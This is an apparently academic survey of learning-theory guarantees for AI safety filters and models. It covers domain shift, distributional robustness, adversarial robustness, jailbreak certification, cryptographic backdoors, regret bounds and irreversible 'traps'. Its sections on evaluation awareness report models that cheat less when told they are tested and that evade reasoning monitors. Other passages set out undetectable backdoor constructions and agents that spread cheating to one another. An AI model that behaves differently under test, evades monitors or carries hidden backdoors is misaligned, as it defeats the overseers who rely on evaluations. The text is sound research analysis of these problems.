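To prove the bound, let h* be the filter that achieves λ. On a target output, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. The divergence limits how much more often they disagree on target outputs than on source outputs. On a source output, they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

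The company can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source outputs from target outputs. If the classifier does badly, the distributions are probably similar with respect to H. But a certificate needs an upper limit on the divergence, and a trained classifier gives only a lower one, because a better classifier might exist. Finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. The theorem's allowance for sampling error is also large. For half-planes, with 10,000 unlabelled outputs from each distribution, it adds 32 percentage points at 95% confidence, and with a million it adds almost 4.

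Ben-David and colleagues tried the approach on Amazon reviews, using a classifier that labeled reviews as positive or negative. When the source was book or DVD reviews and the target was clothing reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, so the bound was vacuous. The distance was still useful for comparing sources, since more distant sources gave higher target error.

λ is harder to deal with, because it depends on the target labels. Anyone who had enough labelled target data to estimate it accurately, as Ben-David and colleagues remark, would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews because one classifier that recognises words of praise and complaint probably works for every product. A safety filter offers less reason for that assumption if the new market has different slang or different laws about harmful content.

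A popular family of methods trains a network to represent source and target inputs so that a classifier cannot tell them apart. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) observe in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that researchers often justify these methods as minimising two of the bound's three terms. The remaining term, λ, can grow in the process. If the network gives safe source outputs and unsafe target outputs the same representation, the divergence disappears, but no filter using that representation can classify both correctly.

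### What no method can do without target labels

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with a simple construction. Suppose that harm scores are multiples of 0.001. The labelled sample contains only odd multiples, all of them safe, and deployment produces only even multiples. Any range of scores contains almost the same share of the sample as of the deployment data, so the divergence for filters with a single cutoff is tiny. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no score occurs in both sets and so none changes its label.

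The deployed outputs might all be safe or all be unsafe, and the company's data would be the same in either case. Any filter's error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them the filter is wrong at least half the time. More data of the same kind would not help. The earlier bound still holds because λ is 0 if the deployed outputs are safe and close to 1 if they are unsafe, but the company doesn't know which value applies.

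A companion theorem shows that a small λ is also not enough if the divergence is large. Learning is possible when both are small, and assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either condition.

The same paper shows that reweighting can turn a filter that is always right into one that is always wrong. Suppose training scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outputs are safe except between 0.7 and 0.9. A filter that passes everything below a single cutoff makes the fewest errors with a cutoff of 0.7, although it wrongly blocks the safe outputs above 0.9. After release, every score is above 0.9. If those outputs are safe, the original filter is always wrong, and reweighting removes every error by moving the cutoff to 1. If they are unsafe, the original filter is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. Interleaving the scores, as before, makes both cases consistent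 with covariate shift, so the company cannot tell whether reweighting will help.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the sample and deployment distributions relate, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect, but when the inputs are conversations, the number of possible inputs is astronomically large.

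### Guarantees over a ball of distributions

The company may not know what its future traffic will look like. It can instead seek a guarantee that covers every distribution within a certain distance of the one it sampled. This approach is distributional robustness, and the set of nearby distributions is called a ball. Capping the density ratio at 1,000 defines one kind of ball. Another common kind limits the KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the sampled one to a radius R. The worst distribution in that ball makes failures as common as the radius allows, so the highest possible risk is the largest p for which

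kl( p || certified risk ) ≤ R.

For a certified risk of 3 in a million and R = 0.01, the limit is 0.18%, about 600 times the certified risk. With R = 0.1, it is about 1.35%. A radius of 0.01 allows only a small shift. An observer who knew both distributions exactly would need about 300 outputs, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the shift had happened. Yet such a shift can make rare failures hundreds of times more common while barely changing anything else.

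Someone has to choose the radius by judgement, because the labelled sample does not determine it. Comparing last year's traffic with this year's would not settle it either. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples cannot give accurate estimates of KL divergence for arbitrary distributions, and even a perfect estimate would not rule out a larger shift next year. A developer who wants a certificate has a reason to choose a small radius, so it makes more sense for a regulator or an independent assessor to set it.

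### Shifts that the system causes

Releasing a filter changes the requests it receives. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of unsafe requests in testing because of how they are worded. If one in ten of the users it blocks then learns a wording that works, about 10% of unsafe requests will get through, a hundred times the tested rate. Users don't have to be skilled attackers to do this. A sample collected before the release can't include this change, because it depends on which filter the company released.

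Retraining on new traffic reduces the mismatch. But according to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, such online training limits only the average error, so individual errors can still occur.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If some cue appears in every test and never in deployment, the two have no inputs in common, like the odd and even scores above. The model could then pass any number of tests and still have any failure rate in deployment.

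peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect of one such cue on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model worked on a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment, but the size of the effect matters for certificates. If a tester ran the task 1,000 times with the line and saw 70 cases of cheating, the test-set bound would be 8.5%, a quarter of the rate without the line.

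*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for evaluation awareness.

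OpenAI reported a similar trend in its November 2026 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone cannot show whether he is right, since they would look the same whether the model's behaviour in deployment had stayed constant or worsened.

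In September, OpenAI cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because the models might have learned to evade detection. The rule of three supports the opposite inference, since more clean tests always lower its upper bound on risk. METR's assessors think that resolving this worry requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

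A model that recognises every test would still give valid results if recognising them didn't change its behaviour. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. Testers can check for this invariance with cues they know how to add or remove, as peralice did, but not with cues they have not thought of.

### How far alignment training carries over

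Developers hope that a model trained to behave well in some situations will behave well in others. *Learning Theory* explains that training data alone cannot ensure this, because infinitely many functions fit the data but differ on other inputs, and which one a model learns depends on the biases of the training process.

Suppose a developer trains a model on fictional ethical dilemmas until it behaves well in all of them, then tests it on new dilemmas from the same collection. A held-out bound computed from that test could be valid for such dilemmas but useless for predicting how the model behaves when it manages a company's computers.

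According to AISI, it is an open question when networks that appear aligned on their training distribution will stop behaving that way in new situations. AISI also says that most current explanations of language models' failures outside that distribution are stories told after the fact, not quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. Such explanations don't provide a value for the divergence or λ in a bound.

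### Failures that come together

Dependence causes trouble even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose a sample of n outputs consists of groups of m, such as conversations, and the failures of any two outputs in a group have correlation ρ. For estimating an average failure rate, the effective sample size is

n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

With 10,000 outputs from conversations of 50 messages each, a correlation of 0.5 between outputs in the same conversation reduces the effective sample size to 392, and a correlation of only 0.02 cuts it by about half. The reduction is greatest if all the outputs belong to one group, as they might if every test ran in the same week with the same version of a search tool. The effective size then can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.01, a billion outputs are equivalent to no more than 100 independent ones.

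Correlation between failures also matters after release. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day, whether or not the copies fail independently. If their failures are independent, a day with 100 failures is practically impossible. If a shared flaw makes them all fail under the same conditions, there is a 0.1% chance each day that all 1,000 fail. Correlation also makes a second copy less useful as a check on the first. The chance that both fail on a given day is one in a million if their failures are independent, but one in a thousand if they fully share the flaw.

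Agents that work together might also pass failures to one another. Suppose an agent cheats 2% of the time if none of its neighbours cheats, and 40% if at least one does.

A test of isolated agents would miss this, because no agent in it sees a teammate cheat. The failure rate in a network depends on how far cheating has spread. If half the agents have a cheating neighbour, 21% of all agents cheat. A company could restore independence by treating each network as one trial. If 300 separate networks ran without an outbreak of cheating, then by the rule of three the chance of an outbreak would be at most 1% per network, at 95% confidence. With 100 agents in each network, that test would take 30,000 agents, and its result would apply only to networks of the same size, running the same models on the same kinds of task.

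## Learning that must withstand an adversary

The distribution of inputs can also shift because someone is trying to make the model fail. If a filter misses one wording in a million, a random sample will almost never contain it, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. Learning theorists model this by letting an adversary alter each input before the model receives it.

### Robust risk

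For each input x, let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x, including x itself. Robust risk is the probability that a fresh example (x, y) from D has at least one substitute in U(x) that the model labels wrongly. If U(x) contains only x, robust risk equals ordinary risk.

Suppose the company's filter represents each output as 10,000 numbers. Each number averages +1 for unsafe outputs and −1 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 5. The filter adds them up and flags the output if the total is positive. The total for an unsafe output averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so the ordinary risk is practically zero.

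Now let the adversary change each number by up to r. The worst change lowers the total of an unsafe output by 10,000r.

- With r = 0.25, the total still averages 7,500, and robust risk is practically zero.
- With r = 1, the total averages zero, and robust risk is 50%.
- With r = 2, which is less than half the natural spread of each number, robust risk is nearly 100%.

An ordinary test would give the same excellent result in all three cases.

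For any linear classifier, the adversary can move the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. For a neural network, finding the worst input in U(x) is usually intractable, so testers run attacks instead. An attack that finds nothing may be too weak. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) cites a long series of defences that worked only until someone designed a stronger attack.

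### The extra data that robustness can take

The filter above already had the right weights. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) asks how many examples a learner needs to find such weights. In its Gaussian model, the noise in each feature grows with the fourth root of the number of features. Using a single labelled example as the weights gives a classifier with low ordinary risk.

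For the filter's 10,000 features, that one-example classifier has an ordinary risk of about 0.006%, but its robust risk at r = 0.25 is about 53%. Each weight is mostly noise, which cancels on a random input, but the adversary can shift every feature against the sign of its weight at once. Averaging three examples lowers the robust risk to about 0.6%. With 100 million features and noise scaled to match, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but reaching a robust risk of 1% takes about 120 examples.

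Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a fixed r, the required number of examples grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. With substantially fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust risk close to 50%.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding erases the adversary's changes. MNIST images are mostly black and white, which may explain why networks had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it correctly classified 87% of the test images.

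In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found the same problem in adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst altered version of each example that an attack can find. Long training substantially raised the robust error on test data across four image collections, though it usually does little harm to ordinary networks. Stopping early matched the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training.

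More data helps adversarial training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes experiments that added 20 million generated images to CIFAR-10. Without them, the best network appeared after fewer than 90 of 400 passes through the data, whereas with them it appeared at the end. However, we cannot count generated images as independent draws from the real distribution when computing a bound, so they may improve the network without tightening its guarantee.

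Results on Rademacher complexity are similar. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proved that for linear classifiers the robust version is never smaller than the ordinary one. The robust version also grows with the number of features unless training limits the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same sum that the adversary multiplies by r. For neural networks, some theorists bounded the complexity of a substitute loss that is easier to analyze, but *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such a bound does not limit the gap in robust error.

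### When no model in the class will do

In ordinary PAC learning, a learner can always return a member of the hypothesis class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that a learner restricted to that class can fail when there is an adversary.

Suppose there are 30 harmful messages, each with many possible rewordings. Every filter in H catches all 30 original messages, but for 10 of them it misses one rewording. H contains a filter for every choice of 10 messages, and no two filters miss the same rewording. H has VC dimension 1, the same as the class of thresholds.

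Users send only 20 of the messages, all equally often. A filter whose weak spots all lie among the other 10 is perfectly robust, but the company doesn't know which 20 messages users send. After seeing 10 examples, it can choose a filter with no weak spot on those, but users also send at least half of the remaining messages. On average, at least five of the filter's ten weak spots fall on messages that users send, so its robust risk averages at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined ever larger versions of this problem into a single class of VC dimension 1 on which no sample size is enough.

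The company can avoid this problem by using a filter outside H. No two filters in H miss the same rewording, so a majority vote of any three catches every rewording. Montasser and colleagues proved that every class with a finite VC dimension d has a robust learner that is improper, meaning it may output a predictor outside the class. Their algorithm trains filters on small subsets of the sample and combines them until their majority vote correctly classifies every allowed version of every training example. A few examples determine each filter, so a compression bound limits the robust risk. But their bound on the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with d.

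In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the need for extra examples. If some member of H is perfectly robust, (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, up to a constant factor, the same as without an adversary. Montasser had independently proved this bound slightly earlier by another method. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the ordinary rate for the case where no member is perfectly robust.

The method trains a robust filter on every subset of the sample and takes a majority vote. Suppose the company leaves an example out of the sample and the vote then fails on a rewording of it. At least half of the filters trained without the example must fail on that rewording, while every filter trained with it succeeds. A failure therefore shows that the filter was not trained on the example. If there were many such examples, the filters would have to fail in many different combinations, and the Sauer-Shelah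 lemma limits how many combinations H allows. There are therefore at most 60d such examples, so the average robust risk is at most about 60d/n. For half-planes and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1.8%. Nobody could train on all 2^10,000 subsets, so the theorem establishes how much data is necessary but doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

This result is compatible with the Gaussian model. In the worst case over distributions, the number of examples needed to learn a linear classifier is proportional to the number of features, with or without an adversary. Ordinary learning in the Gaussian model needs far fewer examples, so robust learning can need more there and still stay below the worst case.

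### Non-vacuous bounds on robust risk

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds on the robust risk of neural networks. Earlier, *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gave non-vacuous bounds for weaker quantities, such as the error rate averaged over random changes to the input. A model that fails on one change in a million does well on that average, but an attacker can still defeat it by finding that one change.

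Mustafa and colleagues let the adversary move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to R. To avoid searching for the worst change, they used randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer. A small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the proportions of the answers much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, above one half, then no change shorter than

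σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, this radius is about 1. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 1 allows the adversary to change one of them by 1 or all of them by 0.018.

They counted an image as an error if the smoothed answer was wrong or the radius was smaller than R. This loss is never below the robust loss, and the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it directly. To estimate the loss, they drew 300 networks from the posterior and had each classify 10,000 noisy copies of every image.

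They obtained non-vacuous bounds, at 97% confidence, for an MNIST network with 4.8 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with 41 million. The bounds were barely higher than the certified error rates on held-out images. Training the CIFAR-10 network and computing its certificate took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors. As with ordinary PAC-Bayes certificates, the result depended on a prior trained on part of the data (70% for CIFAR-10). With an untrained prior, the CIFAR-10 predictor did no better than guessing.

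The method covers only small changes. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same answer, this shows only that p is at least 99.93%, which limits the radius to 1.6 for σ = 0.5 and 0.8 for σ = 0.25. In the experiments with σ = 0.25, the bounds collapsed once R reached 0.7. An earlier workshop version, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (2023), notes that the bounds apply only to randomized predictors and Euclidean distance. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) extends the combination of PAC-Bayes and smoothing to majority votes.

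### One input or the whole population

Randomized smoothing certifies one input at a time. The certificate requires no assumption about where the input came from, and a company can compute it when the input arrives. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that the answer is correct. A filter that passes everything would have a perfect certificate for every input. A bound on robust risk covers correctness, but only on average over D, and it does not identify the vulnerable inputs.

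A held-out test can connect the two. The company runs the certification procedure on n fresh labelled inputs, counts an input as a failure if the model's answer is wrong or the certified radius is too small, and applies the test-set bound. If 900 of 1,000 inputs pass, then with 95% confidence at least 85.7% of new inputs would pass. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes a similar step for random changes, using Hoeffding's inequality. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes for individual certificates that need less computation, with guarantees that hold on average over inputs.

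All these population bounds assume that the adversary alters an input x drawn at random from D. Someone attacking a chatbot writes the whole message and can start from an input that D almost never produces. Even if the robust risk is 1%, the attacker can choose every input from the vulnerable 1%.

### When nobody can list the allowed changes

Every theorem so far assumes that U is known. A limit on pixel changes reasonably models image alterations that a person would not notice, but no similar limit on changes to text captures what attackers do. They translate a request, present it as fiction or spread it over several messages, and the result may share hardly a word with the original.

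If U is too narrow, the certificate does not cover real attacks, and if U is too wide, no useful filter can satisfy the certificate. Montasser and colleagues note that when U(x) contains every possible input, the best predictor gives the same answer to all of them.

A company can still certify robustness to a fixed list of attacks. For example, it could apply 1,000 known jailbreak templates to each of 299 random harmful requests and count a request as a failure if any template succeeds. If there are no failures, the robust risk for that list is at most 1% at 95% confidence, but this guarantee does not cover templates outside the list.

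Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, treat jailbreaking as a statistical problem. In their framework, a model pretrained on text that includes harmful behaviour learns to imitate that behaviour. Under their assumptions, later alignment training cannot rule out that some change to the prompt will bring it back.

AISI lists a PAC-Bayes or compression bound on the remaining probability of a jailbreak as an open question, and knows of no prior work on it. Such a bound would require specifying a distribution over attacks, but attackers would switch to whichever attacks still worked. AISI also warns that arguments about average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states.

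### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The attacker may also be the person who trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any classifier. Such a scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures.

Suppose a contractor trains the company's filter and adds a signature check. If certain details of the input form a valid signature, the filter gives the answer the contractor wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as it would without the check. The contractor can use a secret key to slightly alter any message so that it carries a valid signature. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the check changes the filter's answer.

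Therefore, no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads answers can distinguish the two. If a guess has a 2^(−128) chance of being a valid signature, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have about a one in a trillion chance of having found one. A test-set bound for the backdoored filter would still be correct, because valid signatures practically never occur in ordinary traffic. The filter could have an ordinary risk close to zero and still fail whenever the contractor chose. If U includes the contractor's small alterations, the filter's robust risk is 100%. A model could also pass these tests if it, rather than a contractor, chose when to fail.

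Someone who inspected the program might notice the signature check. For certain algorithms that learn from random features, Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. They conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible in general. The backdoor that survives this inspection was built for specific algorithms, not today's language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned training data lack this cryptographic protection against detection.

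In 2025 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues showed that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, suppose the correct answer is whether a fixed set of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. To classify an input x, the company picks a random string r and runs the model on two strings: r itself, and x with its bits flipped wherever r has a one. The correct answer for x is "odd" exactly when the correct answers for these two strings differ, so the company compares the model's two outputs. Each string on its own is uniformly random, so neither preserves a signature hidden in x. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, this procedure is wrong on any given x at most 2% of the time, even if an adversary chose x. The procedure turns an average guarantee into one for every input, but it requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure,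 and the labels "safe" and "unsafe" have no such known structure.

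## Regret bounds and learning when mistakes cannot be undone

The bounds on robust risk assume that each input starts as a random draw from D. Online learning drops this assumption and allows an opponent to choose every input. The learner makes one decision after another and improves as it goes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that risk cannot be defined without a probabilistic model. Online bounds instead limit the number of mistakes the learner makes while learning.

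### Learning by elimination

Suppose the company's filter works in rounds. In each round an opponent picks an output, the filter labels it, and a reviewer reveals the right label. If the opponent could also choose the labels freely, it could make every answer wrong. The lecture notes *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) therefore begin with the case where at least one filter in H agrees with all the labels.

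A company that uses any filter with a clean record so far could make N − 1 mistakes with N candidates, because each mistake might eliminate only one of them. The halving algorithm does much better by taking a majority vote of all the filters with a clean record. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of those filters were wrong, and the algorithm removes them. After M mistakes at most N/2^M filters remain. The perfect filter always remains, so

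M ≤ log₂ N.

For the 2^100 filters in the first section, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether the company labels ten thousand outputs or ten trillion.

A similar limit holds when there are many right answers and the learner sees only one of them. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) applies a 2025 result by Joshi and colleagues to language generation. After each prompt, the learner sees an example of a correct response but does not find out whether its own response was also correct. If the true standard of correctness is one of N candidates, some algorithm still makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

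### Littlestone dimension

For infinite classes, the relevant quantity is the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. The opponent's plan can be drawn as a tree in which each branching point holds an input and the correct label decides which branch comes next. A class shatters the tree if, for every path through it, some member of the class agrees with all the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

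An opponent with such a tree can contradict the learner at every level, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. A variant of halving achieves this bound by predicting the label for which the hypotheses in H that predict it have the higher Littlestone dimension, instead of the label that more hypotheses predict. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, found the corresponding quantity for randomized learners.

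Thresholds are much harder to learn in this setting. They have a VC dimension of 1, and 369 random examples are enough to learn one to within 1%. But an opponent who chooses the examples and their labels can start with a harm score of 0.5. If the filter flags it, the opponent labels it "safe", which puts the true cutoff higher, and tries 0.75 next. If the filter passes it, the opponent labels it "unsafe" and tries 0.25 next. The opponent can keep choosing the midpoint of the remaining range and make the filter wrong in every round, while some cutoff still fits all the labels. The Littlestone dimension of thresholds is therefore infinite.

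Either of two restrictions makes thresholds learnable again. The first is to limit the number of cutoffs. If the company stores scores in 32 bits, there are only about 2^32 cutoffs, and the halving algorithm makes at most about 32 mistakes. The second is to limit the opponent, who must choose a distribution from which each input is drawn instead of choosing the input itself. In 2024 Nika Haghtalab and colleagues showed that a finite VC dimension is then enough for learning, provided no distribution concentrates too heavily on a small set of inputs.

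### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Usually no filter in H is perfect. The standard measure is then regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed comparator, or "expert", in hindsight.

A learner that doesn't randomize can have very high regret. If one expert always answers "safe" and another always answers "unsafe", an opponent who can predict the learner's answers can make every answer wrong, while one of the experts is right at least half the time.

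The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, avoids this by choosing an expert at random in each round. All N experts start with weight 1, and the chance of choosing an expert is proportional to its weight. After each round, Hedge multiplies every expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number fixed in advance.

The proof tracks the total weight. If the best expert's total loss is L*, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), and the total can't be smaller than that. In a round where the learner's expected loss is ℓ, the total weight is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Starting from N and combining these facts over T rounds gives

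expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), which makes the limit √(T ln N / 2).

With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, Hedge is expected to make at most about 1,860 more mistakes than the best expert, or 0.19% of the rounds. The actual number depends on Hedge's random choices, but with 95% probability the excess is at most about 3,080. Regret bounds of this kind need almost no assumptions (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019). For example, the traffic can change every day without affecting the bound.

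The bound limits only how many more mistakes Hedge makes than the best expert. If the best expert mislabels 2% of outputs, Hedge may make about 21,860 mistakes. The bound also does not limit when the mistakes occur, so all the excess ones could come in a row or on the most dangerous outputs. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, so if the worst mistake does a million times as much harm as an ordinary one, the company has to count the worst as a loss of 1 and an ordinary one as a loss of one millionth. The bound then allows excess harm equal to 1,860 of the worst mistakes.

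### The low-stakes argument

Some researchers hope that a bound of this kind could support an argument that advanced AI is safe. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to low-stakes settings, where only average behaviour over many decisions matters. He argued that the main difficulty in aligning an AI system in these settings is finding a good training objective. In high-stakes settings, a single decision can be catastrophic.

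The first premise is that no small group of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change expected utility if the system behaves well afterward, and let k be the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. The damage possible before a correction is about ρk, which must be small compared with everything at stake. The premise excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

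The second premise is that developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces. After a distribution shift, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new data corrects this. Developers don't have to anticipate every shift, because each one does little harm before the system is retrained.

Third, the objective has to measure how each decision affects utility. The total utility the system loses, compared with an aligned model, is then the sum of the losses from its individual decisions.

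The last premise is that training has an online regret bound. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has one if the loss is convex, and the total utility then falls short of an aligned model's by at most the order of

ρk√T

over T decisions. The average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows.

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so this last premise rests on analogy rather than proof. Christiano acknowledges this and gives two reasons to expect similar behaviour. First, if SGD fails to find the best weights, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. Second, any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He adds that the experiments he knows of broadly fit this picture, and that he would change his mind if other experiments did not.

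He also concedes that nobody can compute the true utilities, because the effects of some decisions stay unknown for years. Even if every decision is low-stakes, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming, if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

The formula also shows how strong the first premise is. If ρ is 1, retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions, and the hidden constant is 1, the average shortfall falls to 0.01 after 10 billion decisions, which a popular chatbot could reach within weeks. If one decision can do as much damage as a billion ordinary ones, reaching the same average takes 10^28 decisions. Many failures that worry safety researchers are of this kind, abrupt and irreversible. Christiano doesn't claim to cover them. He divides alignment into low-stakes situations and catastrophes, and proposes starting with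 low-stakes situations because they are easier to define.

### Traps

Ordinary regret can overlook irreversible damage because it compares the learner with the experts on the inputs that the learner received. Suppose an agent destroys a company's database on its first day. On every later day, the best expert would also have to work without the database, so the agent looks no worse than the expert.

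*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead measures regret against a policy that acts optimally from the start. A trap is a state that makes this regret grow in proportion to time once the agent enters it. In the simplest example, an agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and if it guesses by a fair coin toss, it loses about half a million in expected reward over a million steps.

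Most guarantees for reinforcement learning exclude irreversible mistakes by assuming that there are no traps, meaning states the agent cannot recover from, or that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for such settings explore by trying everything, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Exploring this way is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

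Kosoy's solution lets the agent delegate the decision at any step to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never does anything ruinous. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very improbable. This could eliminate the true one, so some risk of entering a trap remains.

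If the agent plans over H steps, its regret grows at most like H^(3/4) and its number of delegations at most like H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000 and the bound on delegations by 10. The agent can also become much better than its adviser, who may choose well only occasionally. But the regret bound depends heavily on the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the worst-case bound is vacuous for any horizon below 10^18 steps if the hidden constant is about 1.

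### Surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removed the need for a finite list of hypotheses. In its model, the agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

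A low average risk is not enough for this goal. If each of Hedge's 1,860 excess mistakes carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent would almost certainly not survive them all.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. It can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, and they want the agent to ask in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

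They assume "local generalization", meaning that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent takes the mentor's action from one situation and uses it in another at distance r, its chance of surviving that round changes by at most L × r, for some constant L.

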